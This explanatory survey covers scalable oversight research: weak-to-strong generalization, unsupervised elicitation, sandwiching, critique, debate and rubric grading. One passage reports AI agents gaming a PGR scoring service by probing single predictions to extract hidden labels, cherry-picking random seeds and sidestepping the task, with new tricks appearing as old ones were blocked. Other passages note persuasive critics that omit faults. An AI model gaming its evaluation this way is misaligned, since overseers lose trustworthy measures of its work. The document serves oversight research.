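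The grades also combine different faults. According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' account of the meeting, a solution could need minor revisions because of mathematical errors or inadequate citations. A reward model trained on the grade alone could not distinguish these faults.

### Persuasion

A judge may be unreliable because the model is very good at changing people's minds, as well as because the work is difficult. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

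The experts in this research competed against the AI systems and weren't the audience, so the research doesn't show that a model can talk a chemist into accepting bad chemistry. Being persuaded also doesn't always mean being misled, because good arguments for true claims persuade people too. But persuasive skill works whether or not the model is right, so in training it could raise the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept.

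### Review capacity

A large volume of work is hard to judge even when every output is honest and easy to follow. In software, for example, AI systems can write code faster than people can review it (He et al., 2026).

Suppose a programmer reviews 16 changes a day, spending half an hour on each and catching 70% of the faulty ones. If AI tools raise the number of changes to 64, the programmer has seven and a half minutes for each. Suppose they now catch 30%. If one change in ten is faulty, the faulty changes they miss rise from about one every two days to between four and five a day. Output has quadrupled and undetected faults have increased about ninefold, though the programmer is as skilled as before and the same share of changes is faulty.

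Expert time is scarcer still in research. The First Proof referees wrote at least 78 reports in two days. If every solution had the maximum of three referees, that works out at more than half a day of a specialist's time for each solution of at most 12 pages. The AI systems had 24 hours to produce all their solutions. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of this rise may be because mathematicians have become more willing to mention AI use. But if AI lets them write more papers, the number of referees will not grow to match.

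### Proofs, tests and outcomes in place of a reader

In some fields, nobody has to judge the output by reading it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to train models without a human verdict on each output. A program can check answers, code and formal proofs, or record what happens in an environment, such as who wins a game. Someone who can't follow a chess program's moves can still see that it has won.

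Automatic checks are the strongest reason to think that models can keep improving after they surpass their supervisors, and the survey finds the clearest progress in mathematics and programming. The survey acknowledges that these checks don't cover tasks such as creative writing, where several results may be acceptable. Outcomes are a practical signal only if they arrive soon and depend mostly on the work being judged, so they aren't a practical way to judge a retirement plan.

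Formal proof relies least on a human reader. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a program can check every step of a proof written in it. A flaw hidden in the hardest step, like those the First Proof referees found, would make the check fail. But the check applies only to the statement as written. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean translation omits "greater than 2", a model can refute the statement in one line with the counterexample 2. Lean will accept the refutation because it is valid for the mistranslated statement, but it doesn't disprove Goldbach's conjecture.

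Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 open problems that uses Lean because checking proofs in ordinary language takes so much work. A Google project had already translated 50 of the problem statements into Lean. Epoch AI had an AI model translate the other 18 and then reviewed them, but warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that there may be errors.

This helps human supervision, because reading a short statement is much less work than reading a long proof. But people can miss errors in short statements too. The first example problem that FrontierMath published contained a formula that made no sense. A reader noticed it and wrote, in a discussion under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that apparently nobody had reported it before. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake.

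## Can a strong model learn the right thing from a weaker supervisor?

Labels on difficult work contain mistakes even when experts write them. A model trained on those labels could still make fewer mistakes than the labellers. Pre-training exposes a large language model to a huge amount of code, for example, so the model may already represent the difference between correct and incorrect programs. The labels then only have to indicate that the developer wants correct programs, and labels with many mistakes might do that well enough. Researchers call this elicitation, because the training brings out an ability the model already has.

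The model could instead learn to predict the supervisor. Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 programs as correct or incorrect and gets 800 right. A model that always gives the true answer matches 800 of the labels, while a model that predicts this reviewer's verdicts matches all 1,000. Because training favours matching the labels, it favours copying the reviewer's mistakes if the model can learn to predict them.

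The model can't learn to predict random misclicks. But if the reviewer tends to accept faulty programs that have tidy comments, the model can learn that habit, and a more capable model may learn it more accurately.

### Small models in place of people

To find out which of these happens, researchers need both labels that are worse than the model's best answers and correct answers to check the results against. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) got both in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by replacing the human supervisor with a small language model. The title is their term for a stronger model outperforming the weaker supervisor that labelled its training data.

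They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which they call the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

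If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 100%. The measure doesn't show how large the gap was, since accuracies of 88%, 89% and 90% also give 50%.

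All the models were from the GPT-4 family and had been pre-trained but not post-trained. Pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pre-training the smallest.

| Task | What the model had to predict | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Answers to two-choice questions, for example about ethics or sentiment | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
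| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which reply a human labeller preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, which was surprising because they were trained only to match the supervisors' labels. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language benchmarks but less on chess.

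Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers use human preferences, and it had the worst results. If a supervisor predicted labellers' choices 60% of the time and the ceiling model 75%, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 61.5%. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without better techniques, RLHF would probably work poorly on models much more capable than people. The "correct" labels in this task were human choices from OpenAI's data, so even the ceiling model's accuracy measures how well it predicts labellers' choices rather than how well it recognises good replies.

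The researchers could not explain why this task was so much harder. Perhaps a pre-trained model represents many ideas of a good reply, and a weak supervisor's labels don't single out the one that OpenAI's labellers had in mind. Consistent with this guess, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, both good and bad. This training may have made the relevant features of the replies more prominent. The researchers did not train a chatbot against these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the students' judgement would hold up under overoptimisation.

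### How much the student copies

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can only happen if they repeated some wrong answers. For example, if a supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student that is right on 95% of the questions the supervisor gets right and 45% of those it gets wrong has an accuracy of 75%. On two-choice questions, this student repeats 55% of the supervisor's mistakes and agrees with the supervisor 79% of the time. A student can therefore have a PGR of 50% while copying more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

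Students copied more of the supervisor's errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language benchmarks. But Burns and colleagues needed the correct labels to find that point, so a developer with nothing better than the flawed labels would not know when to stop.

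Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that pre-trained models may have difficulty reproducing the errors of smaller models.

Another experiment supports the idea that flawed labels can point to the right concept. The researchers used correct labels to fit a linear probe that read answers from a model's internal activity. On some of the language benchmarks, the probe was right 72% of the time on the original large model. After the model had trained on a weak supervisor's labels, a new probe fitted the same way was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. Training on labels with mistakes had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity. The new probe was also more accurate than the model's own answers,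 but fitting it still required correct labels.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a confidence loss, an extra term in training that strengthens the student's own answers even when they contradict the labels. In effect, the student trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

Suppose the supervisor labels a program incorrect (0) but the student judges it correct (1). Ordinary training pulls the student's probability that the program is correct towards 0. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.75, so the student can keep its answer with slightly less confidence.

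This method raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it didn't help on every benchmark. It also relies on the student's initial answers being better than the supervisor's. If the student starts out with a common misconception, the extra term makes it harder for the supervisor's correct labels to fix it.

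On chess, a small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one still. The largest student ended up more accurate than when the smallest model supervised it directly. Training in steps helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all on reward modelling.

### Why people may be harder to outgrow than small models

Burns and colleagues point out that their set-up may be easier than the real problem, because a large language model has had little practice at predicting the errors of small language models but a great deal at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. A future model might therefore copy its labellers' mistakes very easily. If so, the finding that larger students copy their supervisor's errors less would not apply to human supervision, and larger students could even copy them more.

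The student models may also have seen the answers during pre-training, at least indirectly. Online forums contain plenty of simple science questions and discussions of whether an action was wrong, so the training data already included examples of people doing these tasks well. There are no such examples for tasks that no person can do, and an ability that a model developed without them might be harder to elicit.

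The researchers ran a small test of this by using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a stronger model that had learned from pictures without labels. The stronger model did much better than AlexNet, so elicitation doesn't always depend on having seen the task performed. But people are very good at recognising objects in pictures, so this isn't a test of superhuman ability either. The team proposed a more direct check, in which schoolchildren would supervise a strong model.

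### When theory predicts that the student will win

Later theoretical work explains how a student can beat its supervisor, and the central idea is that it must fail to fit the supervisor's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the main result, which Charikar and colleagues introduced in 2024, as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

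The misfit is the distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a leftover term that is small in favourable cases. For example, suppose the supervisor's squared error is 5, of which 1 follows patterns the student can represent and 4 follows patterns it can't. The student learns the first part of this error but not the second, so its misfit is 4 and its own error is 1.

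This calculation assumes that the student can represent the correct answer perfectly. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) drops that assumption and shows how much the type of mistake matters. It describes two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, where it does worse than its supervisors. This happens, for example, if the supervisors' error is made up of parts of 1 and 4, the student inherits only one of those parts, and its own limits add 2.

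A developer can't tell these situations apart by studying the supervisors' labels, however many there are. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors and students make identical predictions, but training on a given supervisor's labels helps the student in one case and harms it in the other. The developer needs some correct labels to tell which case applies. The number needed depends mainly on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student, so it may be manageable. These results cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

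Other theories explain the misfit differently. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common assumptions: that the student has more capacity than its supervisor, that its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or that its training stops early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) models early stopping, in which the student learns the simpler patterns in the labels and stops before it learns many of the supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) argues that much of this theory is abstract and usually doesn't guarantee that practical training methods will produce the effect.

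These explanations are not very reassuring about human labellers. A student avoids mistakes that it can't represent or doesn't have time to learn. But the biases that labellers share, such as favouring long or confident replies, are easy to represent and quick to learn, as the reward models trained on WebGPT showed.

### Easy labels for hard problems

Another approach, easy-to-hard training, avoids the flawed labels by having people label only cases they can judge reliably. The developer hopes that the model will apply the same concept to cases people can't judge reliably. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that models trained on easy questions often answered hard questions about as well as models trained on hard ones.

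In the example of the 1,000 programs, a model gained 200 matches by predicting the reviewer instead of giving the true answer. If the reviewer labels only programs they can judge perfectly, the two strategies match the same labels, so the labels favour neither. The strategies give different answers only on the hard programs, which have no labels. The model's answers there depend on whether training happened to strengthen its concept of the true answer or its concept of what the reviewer would say.

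Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a demanding version of this. They fitted a linear probe to a language model's internal activity on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used the probe to detect sequences of computer commands that installed malware. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe ranked a harmless sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 67%. The larger model's result is impressive given how little the two tasks have in common, but a developer with no labelled malware could not have known which probe to trust.

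### Labels without a labeller

If the model already represents the right concept, a developer might not need labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pre-trained model generate its own labels and then trained it on them. (Jiaxin Wen also led the earlier experiment on RLHF and misleading outputs.) Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together, using the score

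score = α × Σ ln P(label | example, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is higher when the model can predict each label from the others, as it can when the labels all follow one concept. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90%, the sum is −0.42, compared with −2.04 at 60%. The number α sets how much the sum counts relative to contradictions.

If labels only had to be predictable, giving every example the same label would be enough. The penalty for contradictions usually prevents this. In preference data, each pair appears both as "A is better than B" and as "B is better than A", so marking every statement true would create a contradiction on every pair.

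The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely based on the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues compared models trained on ICM's labels with models that learned from gold labels or from ordinary human ones.

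| Task | Accuracy with gold labels | Accuracy with human labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The claim that ICM beats human supervision is based on the Alpaca result, but that test measures agreement with people. The gold labels were majority votes among four labellers, while the human training labels came from one labeller per pair. The result shows that the model's own labels were a slightly better guide to the majority choice of four people than one person's labels were. If all four labellers tended to prefer longer replies, the gold labels would tend to favour them too, and a model that had learned the same preference from human writing would score well.

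A task whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgement gives better evidence that a model can outperform people. The researchers took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was by the man, using the bloggers' own statements as the correct answers. Five people they recruited were right 60% of the time. With ICM, which uses no human labels, the model reached about 80%, the same as with gold labels. But this is a narrow statistical skill and each guess takes a single step, so it is very different from checking a long proof.

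Wen and Ankner's team also trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 preference comparisons, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained the chatbot against that reward model. They trained a second chatbot in the same way, but with Anthropic's human labels. Another reward model, which Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, scored the two chatbots about equally on average. The ICM chatbot scored higher on conversation and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Because these scores came from a reward model, they don't establish that the two chatbots were equally good.

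An appendix to the same paper is less favourable to ICM. In direct tests of the reward models, the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. On two difficult sets of questions, the model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, while most of the others did little better than guessing. A strong model was still learning something from good human labels that it couldn't supply itself. The model trained on ICM's labels did beat one trained on only 512 human labels, so ICM may be most useful where labels are scarce.

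ICM also fails when the developer wants something the model can't guess. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems or the instructions pointed to that preference, though labels would have revealed it quickly. Many real preferences are just as arbitrary, such as a company's rules about emojis, and a developer has to communicate them to the model.

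### What the stress tests found

Researchers from the group that published ICM then examined why it worked. In January 2026, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) reported that much simpler methods did nearly as well. Putting a couple of examples with random labels into the model's prompt was enough alone to recover 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many with gold labels. The random labels can't have conveyed the right answers, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of task it was doing. Adding two simple steps, which reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions, raised this to between 83% and 100%.

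Matching gold labels on these benchmarks is therefore a less demanding test than it first seemed. Matching them also depended on having little data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, models trained on gold labels gained around 10 percentage points, while those trained with the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to near-random accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think larger training runs on gold labels teach the model new things, which training on its own labels can't do. They did not test ICM with this much data.

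ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is partly due to leaked answers. Its check for contradictions used the correct labels. When two responses to a question were both true or both false, the check required them to get the same label. If four responses about Europe's cities were all false, a model that recognised one as false would automatically get the other three right.

Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce ICM's results using the published code. They confirmed their settings with ICM's developers and say that other researchers had similar trouble. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. Without correct labels, a developer could not have known to stop at 75%. On the blog posts, they found that the model was right about 75% of the time before any elicitation, compared with about 65% reported earlier, so ICM may have added less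 than it seemed to.

A model can represent many consistent concepts besides truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a 2023 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proved that features unrelated to knowledge could satisfy the consistency test in an earlier unsupervised method. In their experiments, such methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the model's internal activity. Labels based on a political opinion, for example, can predict each other just as well as labels based on the truth. ICM's requirement that labels predict each other may therefore fail to single out the truth, though its developers hoped it would.

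Canavan and colleagues tested this with a wider range of unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods. In mathematics problems with two proposed solutions, they added a line in which a professor endorsed one at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, probably because these features stand out less to the model. Another test used a prompt about whether politicians' statements were factually correct. The labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

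The methods also failed to identify questions with no right answer. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would have given the opinions scores near the middle, but every method gave them scores roughly as extreme as those for the mathematics problems. Combining several methods sometimes helped but didn't reliably fix any of these failures.

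Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or any method that fine-tunes the model, and some of their datasets are artificial. But the failures they found are the ones to expect when people can't check the answers. Common beliefs are a very prominent feature of a model trained on human writing, so on a question where most people are wrong, an unsupervised method could settle on the popular answer and still produce labels that look perfectly coherent. The researchers warn that this failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm, because nobody would have the correct answers needed to detect it.

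### Passing on only what the supervisor learned

Some methods from 2026 keep the weak supervisor but try to filter what the student learns from it. *Allspark* (2026) describes a trend towards transferring the change that training made to a weak model instead of the model's whole behaviour. For example, if a small model is trained on mathematics, comparing it with the version from before training shows what it learned. Most of its general weaknesses cancel out because both versions share them.

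*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this by training a larger student on a small mathematics expert, then checking the student on unrelated tasks. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the student's score rose from 38.9 to 54.4 when it learned from the expert's whole behaviour, and to 56.5 when it learned only from how training had changed the expert. Both scores beat the expert's own 51.8. On an instruction-following benchmark, learning from the whole behaviour lowered the student's score from 26.3 to 25.9, while learning only from the change raised it to 27.0. The 0.4-point drop is too small to mean much alone, but it would be expected if the student had copied some of the expert's limitations. The same subtraction has no obvious equivalent for a human labeller, since nobody has a copy of the labeller from before they learned the task.

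### AI agents that search for better methods

In April 2026, AI agents appeared to solve much of the problem in five days. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 a weak supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The agents proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The main task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, much like the reward modelling task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered about 10% of the gap. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

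Several of the agents' methods combined ideas from both lines of research. One, with a PGR of 93%, looked for a consistent true-or-false direction in the student's internal activity and gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with it. It also rewarded the student for choosing the same reply when the order of the two replies was swapped. Another, with a PGR of 78%, estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each example and used this to correct the labels, similar to the methods that weight human labellers by reliability.

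The 97% probably overstates the progress. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and learn their PGR each time. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the version that scored best. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label for that example. On the coding task, agents ignored both the supervisor and the student and ran the programs to find out which ones worked. The human researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and as they blocked the old ones, the agents found new ones.

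Tests on new data are more informative. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks they had not used to develop it, while another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect it might have succeeded if they had drawn out the larger model's own preferences better, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

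These agents could improve so quickly because every attempt was scored against correct answers. Where people can't judge the work, no such score exists, so the agents would have to search for methods on problems with known answers, and those methods would have to transfer to the work people can't judge. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general method would make this possible. In the attempt with Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers could see that the method had not transferred because they still had correct answers to check against.

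## Can assistance make human judgement reliable again?

A developer can help labellers judge difficult work by giving them an AI assistant that explains unfamiliar facts, points out errors or argues the opposite case, and then train a model on the resulting judgements. Most proposals for scalable oversight take this form. The main risk is that the assistant's advice can be wrong, and a labeller who needs it may not be able to tell.

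### Sandwiching

To test whether assistance works, researchers need people who can't judge the task unaided and a way to check how well they did. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design in 2021 that provides both. It is called sandwiching because the model is more able at the task than one group of people and less able than another.

The non-experts work with the model and try to get reliable answers from it. They can question it, cross-check its answers or retrain it, but they can't consult experts or anything experts have written. Experts then score the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert, except that experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong. Researchers can therefore keep improving a method until non-experts succeed with it at the first attempt, without corrections.

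Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first trial in a simplified form. Participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark with questions from school to professional level. Another answered 100 questions about the long passages in QuALITY, with five minutes for each story, which would take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each question had four choices.

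| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with step-by-step reasoning and the best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, according to earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On average, the model's help closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. People working with the model also did better than the model alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers. According to their notes, they asked about separate facts before the whole question, restarted the conversation to see whether the model would give the same answer, and requested quotations they could look up in the story.

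The help also made people overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the group vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

The trial was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. This probably didn't matter much, since their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves. The small sample is a bigger weakness. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model. This was reasonable because the design requires non-experts, but it also removed the people the model was least likely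 to help.

### Critique

Participants in that trial had to work out for themselves what to ask. In critique, a model lists the faults in an output, and the labeller checks the list before giving a verdict. The labeller then only has to decide whether a particular sentence or line of code is wrong, instead of searching the whole output for an error.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked labellers to find flaws in short summaries of longer texts. Labellers who saw eight critiques from a model found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. To check that these flaws were real, the researchers had other labellers write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without assistance and 45% of the time with it, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. The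 share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71% with help and 73% without), so the model had not simply led them to complain more.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code that ChatGPT had written. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a piece of code, checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, and described the bug. They then ranked several critiques of that code. CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review and had a median of five years' Python experience.

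The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. Longer lists of complaints caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

where a larger λ gives a longer critique. They did not know which setting would produce the best training labels.

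How thorough a critic should be depends on the labeller. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are faulty. A cautious critic finds 12 of the faults and reports a nonexistent bug in 4 sound programs, while a thorough one finds 18 faults and reports a nonexistent bug in 24 sound programs. A labeller who believes every report makes 12 mistakes with the cautious critic (8 missed faults and 4 false alarms) and 26 with the thorough one. A labeller who recognises three quarters of the false alarms makes 9 mistakes with the cautious critic and 8 with the thorough one, so the thorough critic is slightly better.

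Contractors filtered CriticGPT's suggestions, often by deleting some. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second labeller rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to, and reading an objection may itself lower a rating.

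The main objection to critique is that a helper may persuade labellers without informing them. A critic trained on labellers' approval is rewarded for convincing criticism, whether or not it is true, and is not penalised for omitting a fault that no one else will find. Saunders and colleagues found signs of such omissions even without reinforcement learning. Their models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to state the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

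Planted errors are a partial answer. The contractors who ranked CriticGPT's critiques knew about at least one real bug in the code, so they could reward a critic for finding it, however persuasive the other critiques were. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automatic tests. However, people can only plant errors they understand. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics could remove some human biases from the labels and introduce new, consistent ones. They did not train a model on the assisted labels to find out.

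### Debate

Debate is meant to counter a model's persuasiveness by giving it an opponent. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

Debate between two models could let a person supervise work that is too long to check. Suppose one model claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $3 million, and its opponent disputes the total. The first model must give a subtotal for each half of the invoices. If the total is wrong and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal is wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong subtotal and the first model must divide it again. After ten rounds the dispute is about one invoice, which the person can read.

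*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested a looser version with questions from QuALITY. The debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't. Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the story. For comparison, some judges took part in an arrangement called consultancy, where they questioned a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which was right half of the time.

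| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive using best-of-n sampling, keeping the argument that another model rated most likely to win. This made AI judges less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate in debates, because there the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

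The judges in this experiment lacked a document, and the debaters could show them verified pieces of it. That help may not carry over to a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations across nine tasks, using weaker models as judges in place of people. Debate gave better results than a single adviser on every task. It was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, its advantage over the judge alone was small or absent.

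A single adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is also an easy baseline to beat, so Kenton and colleagues let the model choose which answer to defend. Without an opponent, the model convinced judges equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when only the proposer argued, and judges rejected correct solutions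 about as often with the critic as without it.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims against the problem. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate. The researchers also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit and took less work.

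The most serious theoretical objection to debate concerns obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can locate. In the invoice example, the opponent always knew which half contained the error. But suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and, as far as either debater can tell, each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right. The whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being right. The opponent is justified in doubting it, but any step they single out will probably be sound, and the judge may conclude that the opponent is wrong.

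One reply is to change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true. In the example, the opponent could give every step a 99.9% chance of being true and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. This is a theoretical result about an idealised debate. Elasky and colleagues list obfuscated arguments among the problems that a safety case for debate would still have to address.

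### Written criteria

Critique and debate help while someone is judging an output. With written criteria, often called a rubric, experts do their part earlier. They write down what a good answer to a question must contain, and a model grades answers against the list. A simple scoring rule is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of the positive criteria

Suppose someone asks an AI whether to stop taking a blood thinner before a tooth extraction. A pharmacist might write a scoring list that gives an answer 5 points for telling them not to stop without asking the prescriber, 3 for explaining the risk of bleeding and 2 for asking which drug they take. An answer that does the first and third scores 7 out of 10. The grader only has to check whether the answer contains each item, which takes less medical knowledge than judging the advice as a whole. The pharmacist writes the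 list once, and the developer can use it on thousands of answers.

The list may leave out something that matters. An answer could meet all three criteria and still recommend treating the pain with ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on blood thinners. It would score 10 out of 10, so training would not discourage the mistake. The usual fix is to read some of the high-scoring answers and extend the list. If the pharmacist notices the ibuprofen and adds a penalty of 8, the answer's score falls to 2. A general criterion such as "contains no dangerous advice" would cover more cases, but the grader would then need much of the pharmacist's knowledge. Either way, someone still has to recognise a bad answer that they didn't anticipate.

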